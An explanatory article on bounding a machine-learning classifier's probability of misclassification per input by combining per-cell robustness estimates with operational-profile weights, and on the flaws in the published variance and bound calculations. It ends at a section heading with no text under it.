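# Combining cell-level robustness estimates into bounds on failures per demand

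## What does a bound on failures per demand claim?

The probability of failure on demand (pfd) measures the reliability of systems that respond to separate events. A demand is one occasion on which the system must respond, and the pfd is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from its real use. Engineers apply the measure to equipment such as nuclear protection systems, which shut a reactor down when its temperature, pressure or neutron flux leaves the safe range. Assessors cannot observe a pfd directly, so they run tests and derive an upper bound with a confidence level, such as "below 0.001 with 95% confidence". *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports that testers ran the computer-based protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, through 5000 simulated demands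 to support a pfd of 0.001.

For a machine-learning classifier, a demand is one input to classify, such as a camera image, and a failure is a wrong label. The classifier's pfd is called the probability of misclassification per input (pmi). In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) also interpret the pmi as the share of inputs that the classifier would get wrong in an endless sequence of independently drawn inputs.

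The assessor has to define what counts as a failure before a bound on the pmi can mean anything. The oracle is the rule or person that decides whether an output was correct, and for a classifier it is usually a human-assigned label. The assessor may count every error or only some. For a traffic-light classifier, counting only the cases where it mistakes red for green gives a smaller pmi than counting all errors.

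The assessor also has to specify the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs the system receives in use. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, proposed it as a quantitative description of how people will use a system, so that developers could concentrate their effort and tests on the parts used most. A pmi is always defined for a classifier and a profile together, so moving the same network from a dry city to a foggy one changes its pmi even though its parameters stay the same.

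### From the definition to a sum over cells

Write $p(x)$ for the operational profile, as a density over the input space $X$, and let $I(x)$ equal 1 if the classifier gets input $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The pmi, written $\lambda$, is then

$$\lambda = \int_X I(x)\,p(x)\,dx .$$

The integral is the total probability of the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. No one can evaluate it directly for images, because there are too many possible images and $I(x)$ is unknown for nearly all of them.

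Now cut the input space into $m$ cells $c_1, \dots, c_m$, regions that do not overlap and that together cover the whole space. The integral over $X$ becomes a sum of integrals, one for each cell. Two quantities describe a cell. Its cell weight $w_i$ is the probability that the next demand falls in it,

$$w_i = \int_{c_i} p(x)\,dx ,$$

and the weights of all the cells sum to one. Its cell failure probability $\lambda_i$ is the chance of misclassification given that the input lies in the cell. Inside the cell the inputs have the density $p(x)/w_i$, so

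$$\lambda_i = \int_{c_i} I(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{w_i}\,dx .$$

Multiplying both sides by $w_i$ shows that the cell contributes exactly $w_i\lambda_i$ to the original integral. Adding the contributions gives

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \lambda_i .$$

This is the law of total probability, and it is exact for any partition of the space, however coarse. A cell with zero weight adds nothing. Error comes in only when an assessor replaces the true weights and cell failure probabilities with estimates.

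The identity took its present form for classifiers in a model from the University of Liverpool. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) calls $\lambda_i$ the "unastuteness" of the cell. Robustness is the tendency of a classifier to give the same answer throughout a small region, so a classifier that answers "dog" to every image is perfectly robust but useless. Astuteness is robustness with respect to the true label, and unastuteness is its complement. The paper uses small cells, dividing a unit square into a 250 by 250 grid for a toy problem with two-dimensional inputs.

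Three cells are enough to see how the sum behaves.

| Cell | Weight | Failure probability | Contribution to the pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0050 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0067 |

The classifier fails on 67 demands in 10,000, and about 50 of those failures happen in cell 3, which receives only 5% of demands. Removing every error from cell 1, which receives 70% of demands, would reduce the pmi only from 0.0067 to 0.0060, while halving the failure probability of cell 3 would reduce it to 0.0042. The pmi is just as sensitive to the weight of cell 3. If cell 3 actually receives 6% of demands and cell 1 receives 69%, the pmi is 0.0077, which is 15% higher.

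Leaving out the weights is worse. The plain average of the three failure probabilities is 0.035, five times the pmi. Dong and colleagues call such an average the average cell unastuteness. They point out that it equals the pmi when the profile is flat, with every cell equally likely, but few real profiles are flat.

### What a run of failure-free tests supports

The simplest way to bound a pmi ignores cells. An assessor draws $n$ demands at random from the operational profile, runs the classifier on them and counts the failures. If each demand fails with the same probability $\lambda$, whatever happened on the demands before it, the tests form a Bernoulli process, the model of repeated tosses of one biased coin. The number of failures $R$ then has a binomial distribution:

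$$P(R = r) = \binom{n}{r}\lambda^r (1-\lambda)^{n-r}, \qquad P(R = 0) = (1-\lambda)^n .$$

Suppose that none of the $n$ tests fails. A classifier with a high pmi would rarely produce such a record, and the higher its pmi the more rarely. The 95% upper bound $u$ is the value at which the record would have had a probability of only 5%:

$$(1-u)^n = 0.05 .$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-u) = -2.996$. For small $u$ the logarithm of $1-u$ is close to $-u$, so

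$$u \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

The approximation is slightly conservative. After 300 failure-free tests it gives 0.0100, and the exact equation gives 0.0099. At 99% confidence the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3. If one test fails, the 95% bound rises to about $4.7/n$.

Under the rule, making the bound ten times smaller takes about ten times as many tests. For 95% confidence, an assessor needs 299 failure-free tests for a bound of 0.01, 2,995 for 0.001 and 29,956 for 0.0001. For a classifier, each test also needs an input with a trustworthy label.

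Bishop and Povyakalo list the conditions that IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety, attaches to this kind of calculation. The test demands must have the same distribution as the demands in operation. The tests must be independent of each other with respect to the cause of a failure, and the testers need an adequate means of detecting any failure. There must be more than 100 tests, with no failures. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a handbook for suppliers of the European Space Agency, gives a simple correction for an oracle, or means of detection, that misses some failures. If the oracle detects only a fraction $O$ of failures, the testers see failures at the rate $O\lambda$, and the bound rises to about $3/(On)$. With 3000 tests and an oracle that detects nine failures in ten, the bound is 0.0011 instead of 0.0010.

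### Confidence and credibility

The 95% in such a bound is easy to misread. Suppose an assessor who does not know that the three-cell classifier has a pmi of 0.0067 tests it on 446 random demands. If none fails, the exact equation gives an upper bound of 0.00669, which is just below the true value, so the assessor's claim is false. The chance of this is $0.9933^{446}$, or 4.99%. Otherwise at least one demand fails, the bound is higher, and the claim is true.

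A frequentist 95% confidence bound guarantees only that, over many test campaigns, the procedure yields a false claim at most one time in twenty. It does not give the probability that this particular classifier's pmi is below the bound. Strigini and Littlewood warn that the confidence level is a free choice, so a supplier can claim any reliability after a few tests by declaring a low enough confidence. For example, ten failure-free tests support the claim that the pmi is below 0.001 with 1% confidence.

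A 95% Bayesian credible bound $u$ on a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) means that, given the test results, there is a 95% probability that the pfd lies below $u$. To calculate the bound, the assessor must first supply a prior, which is a probability distribution for the pfd before the tests. Updating the prior with the test results gives the posterior distribution, and $u$ is its 95th percentile.

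Strigini and Littlewood show why the prior matters with two software components that have to meet the same target. One is small and simple, and a competent team has inspected it thoroughly. The other is large and comes from a company notorious for poor quality. The frequentist calculation requires the same number of tests for both, which seems wrong. To use invented numbers, suppose each component has a pfd of either 0.0001 or 0.01, and the assessor gives the lower value a prior probability of 90% for the first component and 10% for the second. Both pass 300 tests without failure, so both have the same 95% confidence bound of 0.0099. The posterior probability of the lower value is 99.4% for the first component and 69% for the second.

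The two approaches give almost the same result with a flat prior, which treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $n$ failure-free tests, the posterior probability that the pfd lies below $u$ is $1-(1-u)^{n+1}$, which is the frequentist expression with one extra test. The frequentist approach requires 4603 failure-free tests to claim a pfd below 0.001 at the 99% level, and the Bayesian approach requires 4602. This near agreement helps to explain why people so often read a confidence bound as a credible one. The agreement depends on the flat prior and can disappear with a different one, as it does for the second component above.

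### Why anyone sums over cells

Since random demands give a bound so simply, using cells needs some justification, and statistical efficiency is a weak one. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, compared testing that divides the input space with random sampling that ignores the division, and concluded that the division is of little value for most purposes of gaining confidence. The Liverpool model instead relies on cells to reduce human labelling. In the image datasets that researchers have examined, images with different true labels lie at least a certain distance apart. A cell smaller than that distance should contain inputs of only one true class, so a single image labelled by a human can serve as the oracle for any number of machine-generated variations around it. However, if that label is wrong, every test in the cell is wrong too.

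An assessor can also change the cell weights without testing again. Suppose a new customer will use the three-cell classifier with weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. The pmi for that customer is 0.0006 + 0.0010 + 0.0150 = 0.0166, about two and a half times the old figure. Strigini and Littlewood describe the same calculation for spacecraft, where the subdivisions are modes of operation such as launch, orbit and landing. The calculation is valid only if the failure probability within each mode or cell stays the same in the new environment.

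Reweighting the classes of demand can raise an upper bound more than it raises a known total. Bishop and Povyakalo describe a system with five classes of demand that has passed 3000 tests, only six of them in the rarest class. With the profile used in testing, the 95% bound is just under 0.001. If the share of the rarest class rises from 0.2% to 10.2%, at the expense of the most common class, the bound rises to 0.040. The system has shown no new fault, but the bound rises because six tests are very little evidence about a class that now supplies a tenth of the demands.

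The components of the method all existed before 2021. Zhao and colleagues credit earlier work on testing software against its operational profile, which includes Strigini and Littlewood's handbook, and they credit partition testing to Hamlet and Taylor. In *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992) had already combined failure-free random tests with information about the input distribution and prior assumptions about the software. The Liverpool group's contribution was to use robustness measurements, which machine-learning researchers were already making for other reasons, as the evidence for each cell.

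### Two assumptions of independence

These calculations rest on two independence assumptions, the first of which concerns successive demands. The binomial model holds only if a failure on one demand does not change the chance of failure on the next. Salako and Zhao (2022) note in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that assessors often take this for granted. Bishop and Povyakalo consider it reasonable for a reactor protection system, because operators normally reset the system after each shutdown and the software starts again from the same state. The assumption is less obviously reasonable for a classifier that receives successive frames from a moving camera, where misreading one frame makes misreading the next more likely.

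The second assumption is that all the weights and all the cell failure probabilities are independent unknowns. Zhao and colleagues need this to work out the variance of the total, which determines how far the upper bound lies above the estimate, but they concede that the assumption "is hard to justify in practice". Independent errors partly cancel in a sum because some estimates are too low and others too high, but a shared error, which has a single cause and affects many cells at once, does not cancel. In the three-cell example, a sampling routine that never produces blurred images could make the estimates for cells 2 and 3 both too low, and the two errors would add up in the total.

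Strigini and Littlewood had raised a related objection to treating the parts of an ordinary program separately. Test cases from different parts of the input space run some of the same code, and even separate pieces of code come from the same production process. Very poor results in one part should therefore lower an assessor's expectations of the others. The concern is stronger for a classifier, because one trained network produces the answers in every cell.

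## How are cell estimates summed into one figure with an upper bound?

Zhao and colleagues first published the Liverpool group's calculation, and Dong and colleagues repeated it in a longer article that discusses its assumptions more fully. In both papers, the upper bound on the weighted sum depends on the variance of every estimate in the sum, which measures how much that estimate would vary if the assessor repeated the work with fresh data.

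The worked example is the toy problem with the 250 by 250 grid. It comes from a challenge by Siemens Mobility, whose entrants train a classifier on points in a unit square and then claim an upper bound on the chance that it mislabels the next random point. To choose the cell size, Dong and colleagues measured the distance between the two closest points with different labels, defining distance as the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps. It was 0.004013, so they used square cells with sides of 0.004. Two points in one cell are at most 0.004 apart by this measure, so no cell contains data points of both classes. This holds only for the data already collected. More points can reduce the smallest distance but not increase it, and a later point may land in a cell with a point of the other class.

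### Estimating the cell weights

An assessor could estimate each weight by counting the data points in the cell, but a cell without data would then get a weight of zero. The model uses kernel density estimation instead, which replaces each data point with a small hill of probability and adds up the hills. For $n$ data points $X_1, \dots, X_n$ on a line, the estimated density at $x$ is

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{nh}\sum_{j=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x-X_j}{h}\right),$$

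where the kernel $K$ gives the shape of the hill and the bandwidth $h$ gives its width. In two dimensions the divisor is $nh^2$. Dong and colleagues used a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, kernel and set $h$ to 0.2 by cross-validation, which means trying several widths and keeping the one that best predicts data left out of the fit. The weight of a cell is then roughly the density at its centre times its area, which is 0.000016 for every cell in the grid. The approximation does little harm, because the density hardly changes across a cell fifty times narrower than the bandwidth.

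The assessor estimates the variance of each weight with the bootstrap, drawing $n$ points from the original data with replacement and fitting the density again. Repeating this $B$ times gives $B$ density estimates at the centre of each cell. Their sample variance, multiplied by the square of the cell's area, is the variance of the weight.

The bootstrap measures how much the estimates vary from sample to sample, so it misses errors that all samples share. One such error comes from the edges of the square, where a kernel centred on a data point has half its probability outside. If the data were spread evenly over the square, a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.2 would put about 29% of the probability outside, and the weights would add up to 0.71 unless the assessor rescaled them.

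A more serious error arises when the data do not follow the operational profile. Dong and colleagues assume that they do, but concede that developers normally collect balanced training data, with each class well represented, so that the classifier performs well on all classes. Resampling a balanced dataset produces more balanced datasets, so the bootstrap variance can be tiny even when the weights are wrong by a large factor. Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting the data or adding synthetic points with the help of experts who know the application, which is feasible because estimating the profile does not require labels.

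### Estimating the failure probability of a cell

The assessor next needs a correct label for each cell. A cell that contains data points takes their label. If new data put points of both classes in one cell, the model sets that cell's failure probability to 1, which is deliberately pessimistic.

Many cells contain no data at all. For these, the model samples random points in the cell, runs the classifier on them and takes the most common prediction as the correct label. If the classifier gives every point in an empty cell the same wrong label, the estimated failure probability is 0 when the true value is 1. With two classes, the estimate for an empty cell can hardly exceed 0.5, because the majority prediction always counts as right. Dong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. They admit that this is a strong assumption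 if there are regions where the classifier performs very badly, and they suggest paying for human labels there.

With a label in hand, the assessor runs simple Monte Carlo tests, which means drawing $n_i$ random inputs from the cell and counting the errors. The draws are uniform, on the assumption that all inputs in so small a region are about equally likely. If $r_i$ of the tests fail, the estimate and its variance are

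$$\hat\lambda_i = \frac{r_i}{n_i}, \qquad V[\hat\lambda_i] = \frac{\hat\lambda_i(1-\hat\lambda_i)}{n_i-1}.$$

The papers give the variance as a sum of squared deviations from the mean, which reduces to this expression when every test result is 0 or 1.

### Adding up the means and the variances

If the estimates of a cell's weight and failure probability are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means. The estimate of the pmi is therefore

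$$\hat\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \hat w_i\hat\lambda_i .$$

The variance of a product takes one more step. For independent quantities $X$ and $Y$,

$$V[XY] = E[X^2]\,E[Y^2] - E[X]^2E[Y]^2 .$$

Replacing $E[X^2]$ with $E[X]^2 + V[X]$, doing the same for $Y$ and multiplying out leaves three terms. For a cell they are

$$V[\hat w_i\hat\lambda_i] = \hat\lambda_i^2\,V[\hat w_i] + \hat w_i^2\,V[\hat\lambda_i] + V[\hat w_i]\,V[\hat\lambda_i].$$

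The term with $\hat\lambda_i^2$ carries the uncertainty about how often the cell occurs, and the term with $\hat w_i^2$ carries the uncertainty about how often the classifier fails there. The product of the two variances is usually negligible. The model adds the three terms over all the cells to get the variance of the total, $V[\hat\lambda]$, and sets the upper bound with confidence $1-\alpha$ at

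$$u = \hat\lambda + z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{V[\hat\lambda]} .$$

Here $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the corresponding point of the standard normal distribution. For 97.5% confidence it is 1.96.

The three-cell classifier illustrates this method. In this example, the assessor knows the weights exactly and runs 1,000 tests in each cell. The cells have 1, 4 and 100 failures, so the estimates happen to equal the true values.

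| Cell | Weight | Failures in 1,000 tests | Contribution to the pmi | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.0007 | $4.90\times10^{-7}$ |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.0010 | $2.49\times10^{-7}$ |
| 3 | 0.05 | 100 | 0.0050 | $2.25\times10^{-7}$ |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0067 | $9.64\times10^{-7}$ |

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the total variance, is 0.00098, so the 97.5% upper bound is 0.0067 + 1.96 × 0.00098 = 0.0086. Cell 1 accounts for only a tenth of the pmi but half of the variance, because the variance calculation squares its large weight.

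If the assessor had instead drawn 3,000 demands at random from the profile and seen the same failure rate, the standard deviation would have been 0.0015 and the bound 0.0096. Testing by cell gives a tighter bound here because a third of the tests were in cell 3, where most of the failures occur, compared with about 150 tests under random sampling.

The advantage shrinks when the weights are uncertain. Suppose the assessor estimated them by sorting 1,000 logged inputs into the three cells. The variance of a weight is then $w_i(1-w_i)/1000$, and uncertainty about the weights adds $4.78\times10^{-7}$ to the total variance. Nearly all of this comes from cell 3, whose weight multiplies a failure probability of 0.10. The products of two variances add only $0.05\times10^{-7}$. The standard deviation rises to 0.0012 and the bound to 0.0091. Further tests could not bring the standard deviation below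 0.0007, because they do not reduce the uncertainty about the weights.

The 97.5% is best read as an approximate confidence level. Dong and colleagues write the pmi itself as normally distributed, as a Bayesian would write a posterior, but they use no prior, and their variances describe scatter over repeated sampling.

### The covariances that the model leaves out

Write $P_i$ for the product $\hat w_i\hat\lambda_i$. The variance of a sum of such products is

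$$V\!\left[\sum_i P_i\right] = \sum_i V[P_i] + 2\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(P_i,P_j).$$

The covariance of two products is positive if they tend to be too high or too low together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they are independent. The model includes the sum of the variances but leaves out the sum of the covariances. With 62,500 cells there are almost two billion pairs, so the covariances can add up to more than the variances even if the average covariance is very small.

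The model also omits the covariance between the errors in each cell's weight and in its failure probability. The mean of a product is $E[X]E[Y] + \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$, so a correlation between these errors would shift both the estimate of the pmi and its variance.

Dong and colleagues write that they assume independence "largely for the mathematical tractability" and do not argue that it is true of classifiers. They repeat the original paper's concession and defend the assumption by pointing out that earlier reliability models that partition the input space also make it. They expect that Bayesian estimators with joint priors, which describe the cells together instead of one at a time, could relax it.

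The weights cannot be independent, because they must sum to one. In the three-cell example, an assessor who puts too many of the 1,000 logged inputs in cell 3 must put too few in the others. The resulting covariances are negative, and including them would lower the weights' share of the variance by about 4%, so omitting them is harmless there. Kernel density estimation, however, creates positive covariances between neighbouring cells. With a bandwidth of 0.2, one data point raises the estimated density noticeably for a distance of 50 cells in every direction. A few extra points in one part of the square therefore raise thousands of weights together, and if the classifier is weak in that part, the errors add up.

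### The published bounds for three synthetic datasets

Both papers apply the full calculation to the Siemens example and to two further synthetic datasets, one with sparse training data and one with dense. The rows for these datasets are the same in both papers. The last column below, which is in neither paper, gives the bound calculated by putting the printed mean and variance into the formula above.

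| Dataset | Cells | Average cell failure probability | Mean pmi | Printed variance | Printed 97.5% bound | Bound from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 250 × 250 | 0.002982 | 0.004891 | 0.000004 | 0.004899 | 0.0088 |
| Sparse data | 250 × 250 | 0.008025 | 0.008290 | 0.000014 | 0.008319 | 0.0156 |
| Dense data | 500 × 500 | 0.004739 | 0.005249 | 0.000002 | 0.005252 | 0.0080 |

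In the Siemens example, the pmi is 64% higher than the unweighted average of the cell failure probabilities. Dong and colleagues explain that the classifier makes most of its errors near the class boundary, which runs through the middle of the square, where demands are also most frequent. The profile of the sparse dataset is nearly flat, so its pmi and unweighted average differ by only 3%. The calculation took about 0.04 seconds per cell, or 42 minutes for the Siemens grid.

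The printed bounds do not follow from the printed variances. In the Siemens example, the variance is 0.000004, so the standard deviation is 0.002 and the upper bound should be 0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.002 ≈ 0.0088. The printed bound of 0.004899 matches the calculation without the square root, 0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.000004. The other two rows fit the same pattern to within rounding.

There are two possible explanations. The authors may have forgotten the square root when they computed the bounds. The correct bounds would then be nearly twice as high as the printed ones, or about 1.5 times as high for the dense dataset. Or they may have printed standard deviations in a column labelled as variances, and the bounds would then follow correctly from the model.

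The size of the numbers favours a mislabelled column. Suppose for a moment that all $m$ cells have the same weight, $1/m$. The variance of one test result is $\lambda_i(1-\lambda_i)$, which is never more than 0.25, so with $n$ tests per cell the part of the total variance that comes from Monte Carlo testing is at most about

$$m\cdot\frac{1}{m^2}\cdot\frac{0.25}{n} = \frac{0.25}{62{,}500\,n} = \frac{0.000004}{n}.$$

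A variance of 0.000004 would therefore require a single test per cell and a classifier that is wrong half the time in every cell. A Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.2 gives unequal weights, but it keeps each one below about 0.000064, four times the average. This raises the limit on the variance about fourfold at most, which does not change the conclusion.

The papers do not give the number of tests per cell, but a guess of 1,000 allows a rough estimate of the Monte Carlo error. With equal weights and the table's average failure probability of 0.002982, the variance is at most $4.8\times10^{-11}$. The standard deviation is at most about 0.000007, which is close to the printed 0.000004.

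Uncertainty about the weights cannot account for the difference either. The failure probabilities of the 62,500 cells add up to 186, so the two terms that contain $V[\hat w_i]$ contribute at most 186 times the variance of a typical weight. For these terms to reach 0.000004, the standard deviation of a typical weight would have to be about 0.00015, nine times the average weight, which is too large an error for any usable density estimate.

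The printed bounds are therefore probably what the model implies, and the heading of the variance column is probably wrong. The paper cites a public code repository, ReAsDL, and checking the program that produced the table would settle the matter. Applying the published formula to the column as labelled gives a bound of 0.0088 for a classifier that the paper places below 0.0049.

If the column does contain standard deviations, the 97.5% bound is only 0.16% above the mean for the Siemens example and 0.06% above it for the dense dataset. The bounds can be this tight only because the model assumes that cell errors are independent, so the errors of tens of thousands of cells largely cancel. With 62,500 cells that contribute equally, the standard deviation is 250 times smaller than it would be if the errors were perfectly correlated.

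### Cells in which no test fails

The variance formula does not work when a cell passes all its tests. If $r_i$ is 0, then $\hat\lambda_i$ and $\hat\lambda_i(1-\hat\lambda_i)$ are also 0, so all three terms of the cell's variance are 0, including the one for its weight. The calculation therefore gives the cell a failure probability of zero with no uncertainty, however many tests it passed.

Suppose, for example, that a classifier has ten equally weighted cells, each with a true failure probability of 0.001, so the pmi is also 0.001. The assessor runs 100 tests per cell. The probability that none of the 1,000 tests fails is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%, and in that case the model gives an estimate of 0 with an upper bound of 0. If at least one test fails, the bound is about 0.003 or higher, which is above the true pmi. The nominal 97.5% bound therefore holds in only 63% of test campaigns. The simple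 binomial calculation for random demands gives a 97.5% bound of 0.0037 for the same 1,000 failure-free tests.

Zero variances do less damage when the tests find many failures in total, because the sample variance is correct on average. A cell with a failure probability of 0.0001 passes all of its 1,000 tests nine times out of ten and gets a variance of zero. Otherwise it gets a variance at least ten times too large. Over thousands of similar cells these errors balance. The Siemens classifier fails often enough near the class boundary for this to work, so zero variances are probably not the main weakness of its bound. They matter most when the classifier is very reliable or a few heavily weighted cells dominate the total, and an assessor who needs a bound for a safety case is likely to face one of these situations. A Beta prior on each cell would keep the variance above zero.

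The normal distribution is still a poor approximation when there have been only a few failures. The table compares the normal bound for a single cell with the exact binomial bound.

| Failures in 1,000 tests | Normal 97.5% bound | Exact 97.5% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0037 |
| 1 | 0.0030 | 0.0056 |
| 4 | 0.0079 | 0.0102 |
| 100 | 0.119 | 0.120 |

The normal and exact upper bounds almost agree after 100 failures, but after one failure the normal bound is only slightly more than half the exact one. This is because the distribution of a rare count has a long tail towards high values, which a symmetrical normal distribution underestimates.

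The same mismatch is easier to notice in a two-sided interval. In an example from *confidence intervals for ml*, a tutorial on Sebastian Raschka's website, the normal approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.873 to 1.040 for a classifier's accuracy. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so the tutorial cuts the interval off there. An assessor who reports only an upper bound on the pmi does not see the impossible values, because they are below zero, at the lower end of the interval.

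Dong and colleagues justify the normal distribution by assuming that every weight and every cell failure probability is roughly normal. The product of two normal quantities is then approximately normal, and a sum of normal quantities is exactly normal. But the approximation for products is good only when the standard deviations are small compared with the means. Cell 1 of the three-cell example doesn't meet this condition, because one test in 1,000 failed there and the estimate and its standard deviation are both 0.001. The central limit theorem is a better justification, since it shows that a sum of many independent contributions tends towards a normal distribution whatever the distribution of each one. This argument also depends on independence, and it requires that no small group of cells supplies most of the variance.

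More testing would help, but simple Monte Carlo needs on the order of $1/\lambda_i$ tests to find a single failure in a cell. For rare failures, Dong and colleagues recommend adaptive multi-level splitting. The algorithm scores random inputs by how close the classifier comes to a wrong answer, keeps the closest tenth, generates new inputs from those and repeats until it reaches actual errors. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives the failure probability, so six stages of one tenth correspond to one in a million. For the region around one handwritten digit, Dong and colleagues report an estimate of $5.85\times10^{-19}$. No feasible number of ordinary tests could check a value that small, and the estimate assumes that the cell's label is right.

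## What changes when only a sample of the cells is tested?

A computer can test all 62,500 cells of the Siemens grid in under an hour, but images have too many dimensions for a grid. A handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset has 784 pixels, so splitting each pixel's range in two would give $2^{784}$ cells, or about $10^{236}$. Dong and colleagues therefore extended the model so that the assessor tests only $k$ regions.

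The extension starts from $n$ images that the assessor already has. A variational auto-encoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them, turns each image into a point in a latent space. This space has 8 dimensions for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Kernel density estimation gives the density at each point, which is used as the weight $w_i$. The auto-encoder then rebuilds a clean image from the point. The region to test is a norm ball, which contains every image within a fixed distance of the clean one. For MNIST the radius is 0.3, slightly less than 0.369, the smallest distance between images with different labels.

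The assessor draws $k$ of the $n$ balls at random, with replacement and with equal chances, and estimates the failure probability $\hat\lambda_i$ of each. The estimate of the pmi and its variance are

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\hat\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}, \qquad V[\hat\lambda] = \frac{1}{k-1}\left(\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\hat\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i} - \hat\lambda^2\right).$$

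The upper bound is calculated from these two figures as before. Unlike the variance formula for the full grid, this one has no separate terms for the uncertainty of each weight and each failure probability. Dong and colleagues justify this with their Assumption 7, which states that these two sources of uncertainty are negligible compared with the random choice of balls. They consider the assumption defensible when both estimators are fairly reliable and $k$ is much smaller than $n$.

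The condition on $k$ matters because the $n$ images are only a sample of the inputs in use. If the weights are equal and the failure probability varies from ball to ball with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the estimate is about $\sigma^2/k + \sigma^2/n$. The published formula includes only the first term, so when $k$ equals $n$, the formula gives half the true variance. Dong and colleagues report an MNIST result with $k$ = 70,000, the whole dataset, including the 60,000 images used to train the classifier.

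### The image and vehicle results

Dong and colleagues plot the mean, variance and upper bound as $k$ grows, for networks trained normally and networks trained adversarially, meaning on images altered to mislead them. On MNIST the variance oscillates and the bound stays loose, which they attribute to very uneven weights. On CIFAR-10 the weights are more even, and the pmi is closer to the unweighted average of the failure probabilities. The table combines their test errors with the pmi estimates from their largest samples.

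| Dataset and training | Balls tested | Error on test images | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 70,000 | 0.0235 | 0.000474 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 70,000 | 0.0212 | 0.000177 |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 25,000 | 0.0854 | 0.3152 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 25,000 | 0.1628 | 0.0968 |

If future demands resemble the 10,000 test images, the error on those images is a direct estimate of the pmi. For the normally trained MNIST network, this estimate has a standard deviation of only 0.0015, yet the ball method gives a pmi fifty times lower than the test error. For the normally trained CIFAR-10 network, the ball method gives a pmi almost four times higher than the test error. Chance cannot explain gaps this large. The CIFAR-10 network may do much worse on random perturbations than on the original photographs. If so, the result depends on whether such perturbations resemble real demands.

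Dong and colleagues applied the same method to two vehicles. A simulated underwater robot had to recognise six objects, such as a pipe and a docking cage, and its results resembled those for CIFAR-10. Adversarial training lowered its estimated pmi. A physical ground robot had to recognise five traffic signs, and its estimates stabilised as $k$ increased. Adversarial training reduced the ground robot's mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors, from 0.99 to 0.80 on test data. Dong and colleagues take this as a warning that such training can harm reliability if it reduces accuracy too much.

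A falling variance in these plots is weak evidence that an estimate has converged. The formula divides by $k-1$, so the variance it gives tends to fall as the sample grows, even if a few balls hold most of the weight.

### Unequal weights and the effective sample size

Suppose the failure probabilities of the sampled balls are independent, with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and that the weights are fixed numbers. Multiplying a quantity by $w_i$ multiplies its variance by $w_i^2$, so the variance of the weighted average is

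$$V[\hat\lambda] = \frac{\sigma^2\sum w_i^2}{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}.$$

*Effective sample size aggregation* (Pustejovsky, 2019) defines the effective sample size, $k_{\text{eff}}$, as the number of observations in an equally weighted sample that would give the same precision. It equals $k$ when all the weights are equal and is smaller otherwise.

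Take 1,000 sampled balls, of which 10 have a weight of 100 and 990 have a weight of 1. The weights add up to 1,990 and their squares to 100,990, so

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1990^2}{100{,}990} \approx 39 .$$

The published formula divides by 999 instead of 39, so it understates the standard deviation of the pmi estimate by a factor of about five. If the estimated pmi is 0.01 and the failure probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.05, the published formula gives an upper bound of 0.013, while using the effective sample size gives 0.026.

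Dong and colleagues took their formula from a textbook on data analysis in the physical sciences, where a weight usually indicates how precise a measurement is. Dividing by $k-1$ is correct if the variance of each measurement is inversely proportional to its weight. The weight of a ball instead indicates how often an input occurs, not how precisely the assessor knows its failure probability.

The effective sample size has a limitation of its own. R Documentation's *eff_n*, the manual page for a survey-analysis function, warns that it ignores any covariance between the weights and the outcomes. The usual large-sample variance for a ratio takes this covariance into account:

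$$V[\hat\lambda] \approx \frac{\sum w_i^2(\hat\lambda_i-\hat\lambda)^2}{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}.$$

The table applies both formulas to the same 1,000 balls. In each row, the failing balls have a failure probability of 0.1 and the others have zero.

| Failing balls | Estimated pmi | Standard deviation, published formula | Standard deviation, ratio formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of the 990 light balls | 0.0050 | 0.0007 | 0.0009 |
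| 1 of the 10 heavy balls | 0.0050 | 0.0007 | 0.0048 |

The published formula gives the same result in both cases. The ratio formula gives a 97.5% upper bound of 0.0068 in the first case and 0.0145 in the second.

Uneven weights can also explain the oscillation on MNIST. If heavy balls make up 1% of the dataset, a sample of 100 balls has a 37% chance of containing none. The assessor would then see 100 equal weights and calculate an effective sample size of 100, with no sign that the missing balls hold half the total weight. When a heavy ball enters the sample, the estimate and its variance jump.

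### Does the weighting count the profile twice?

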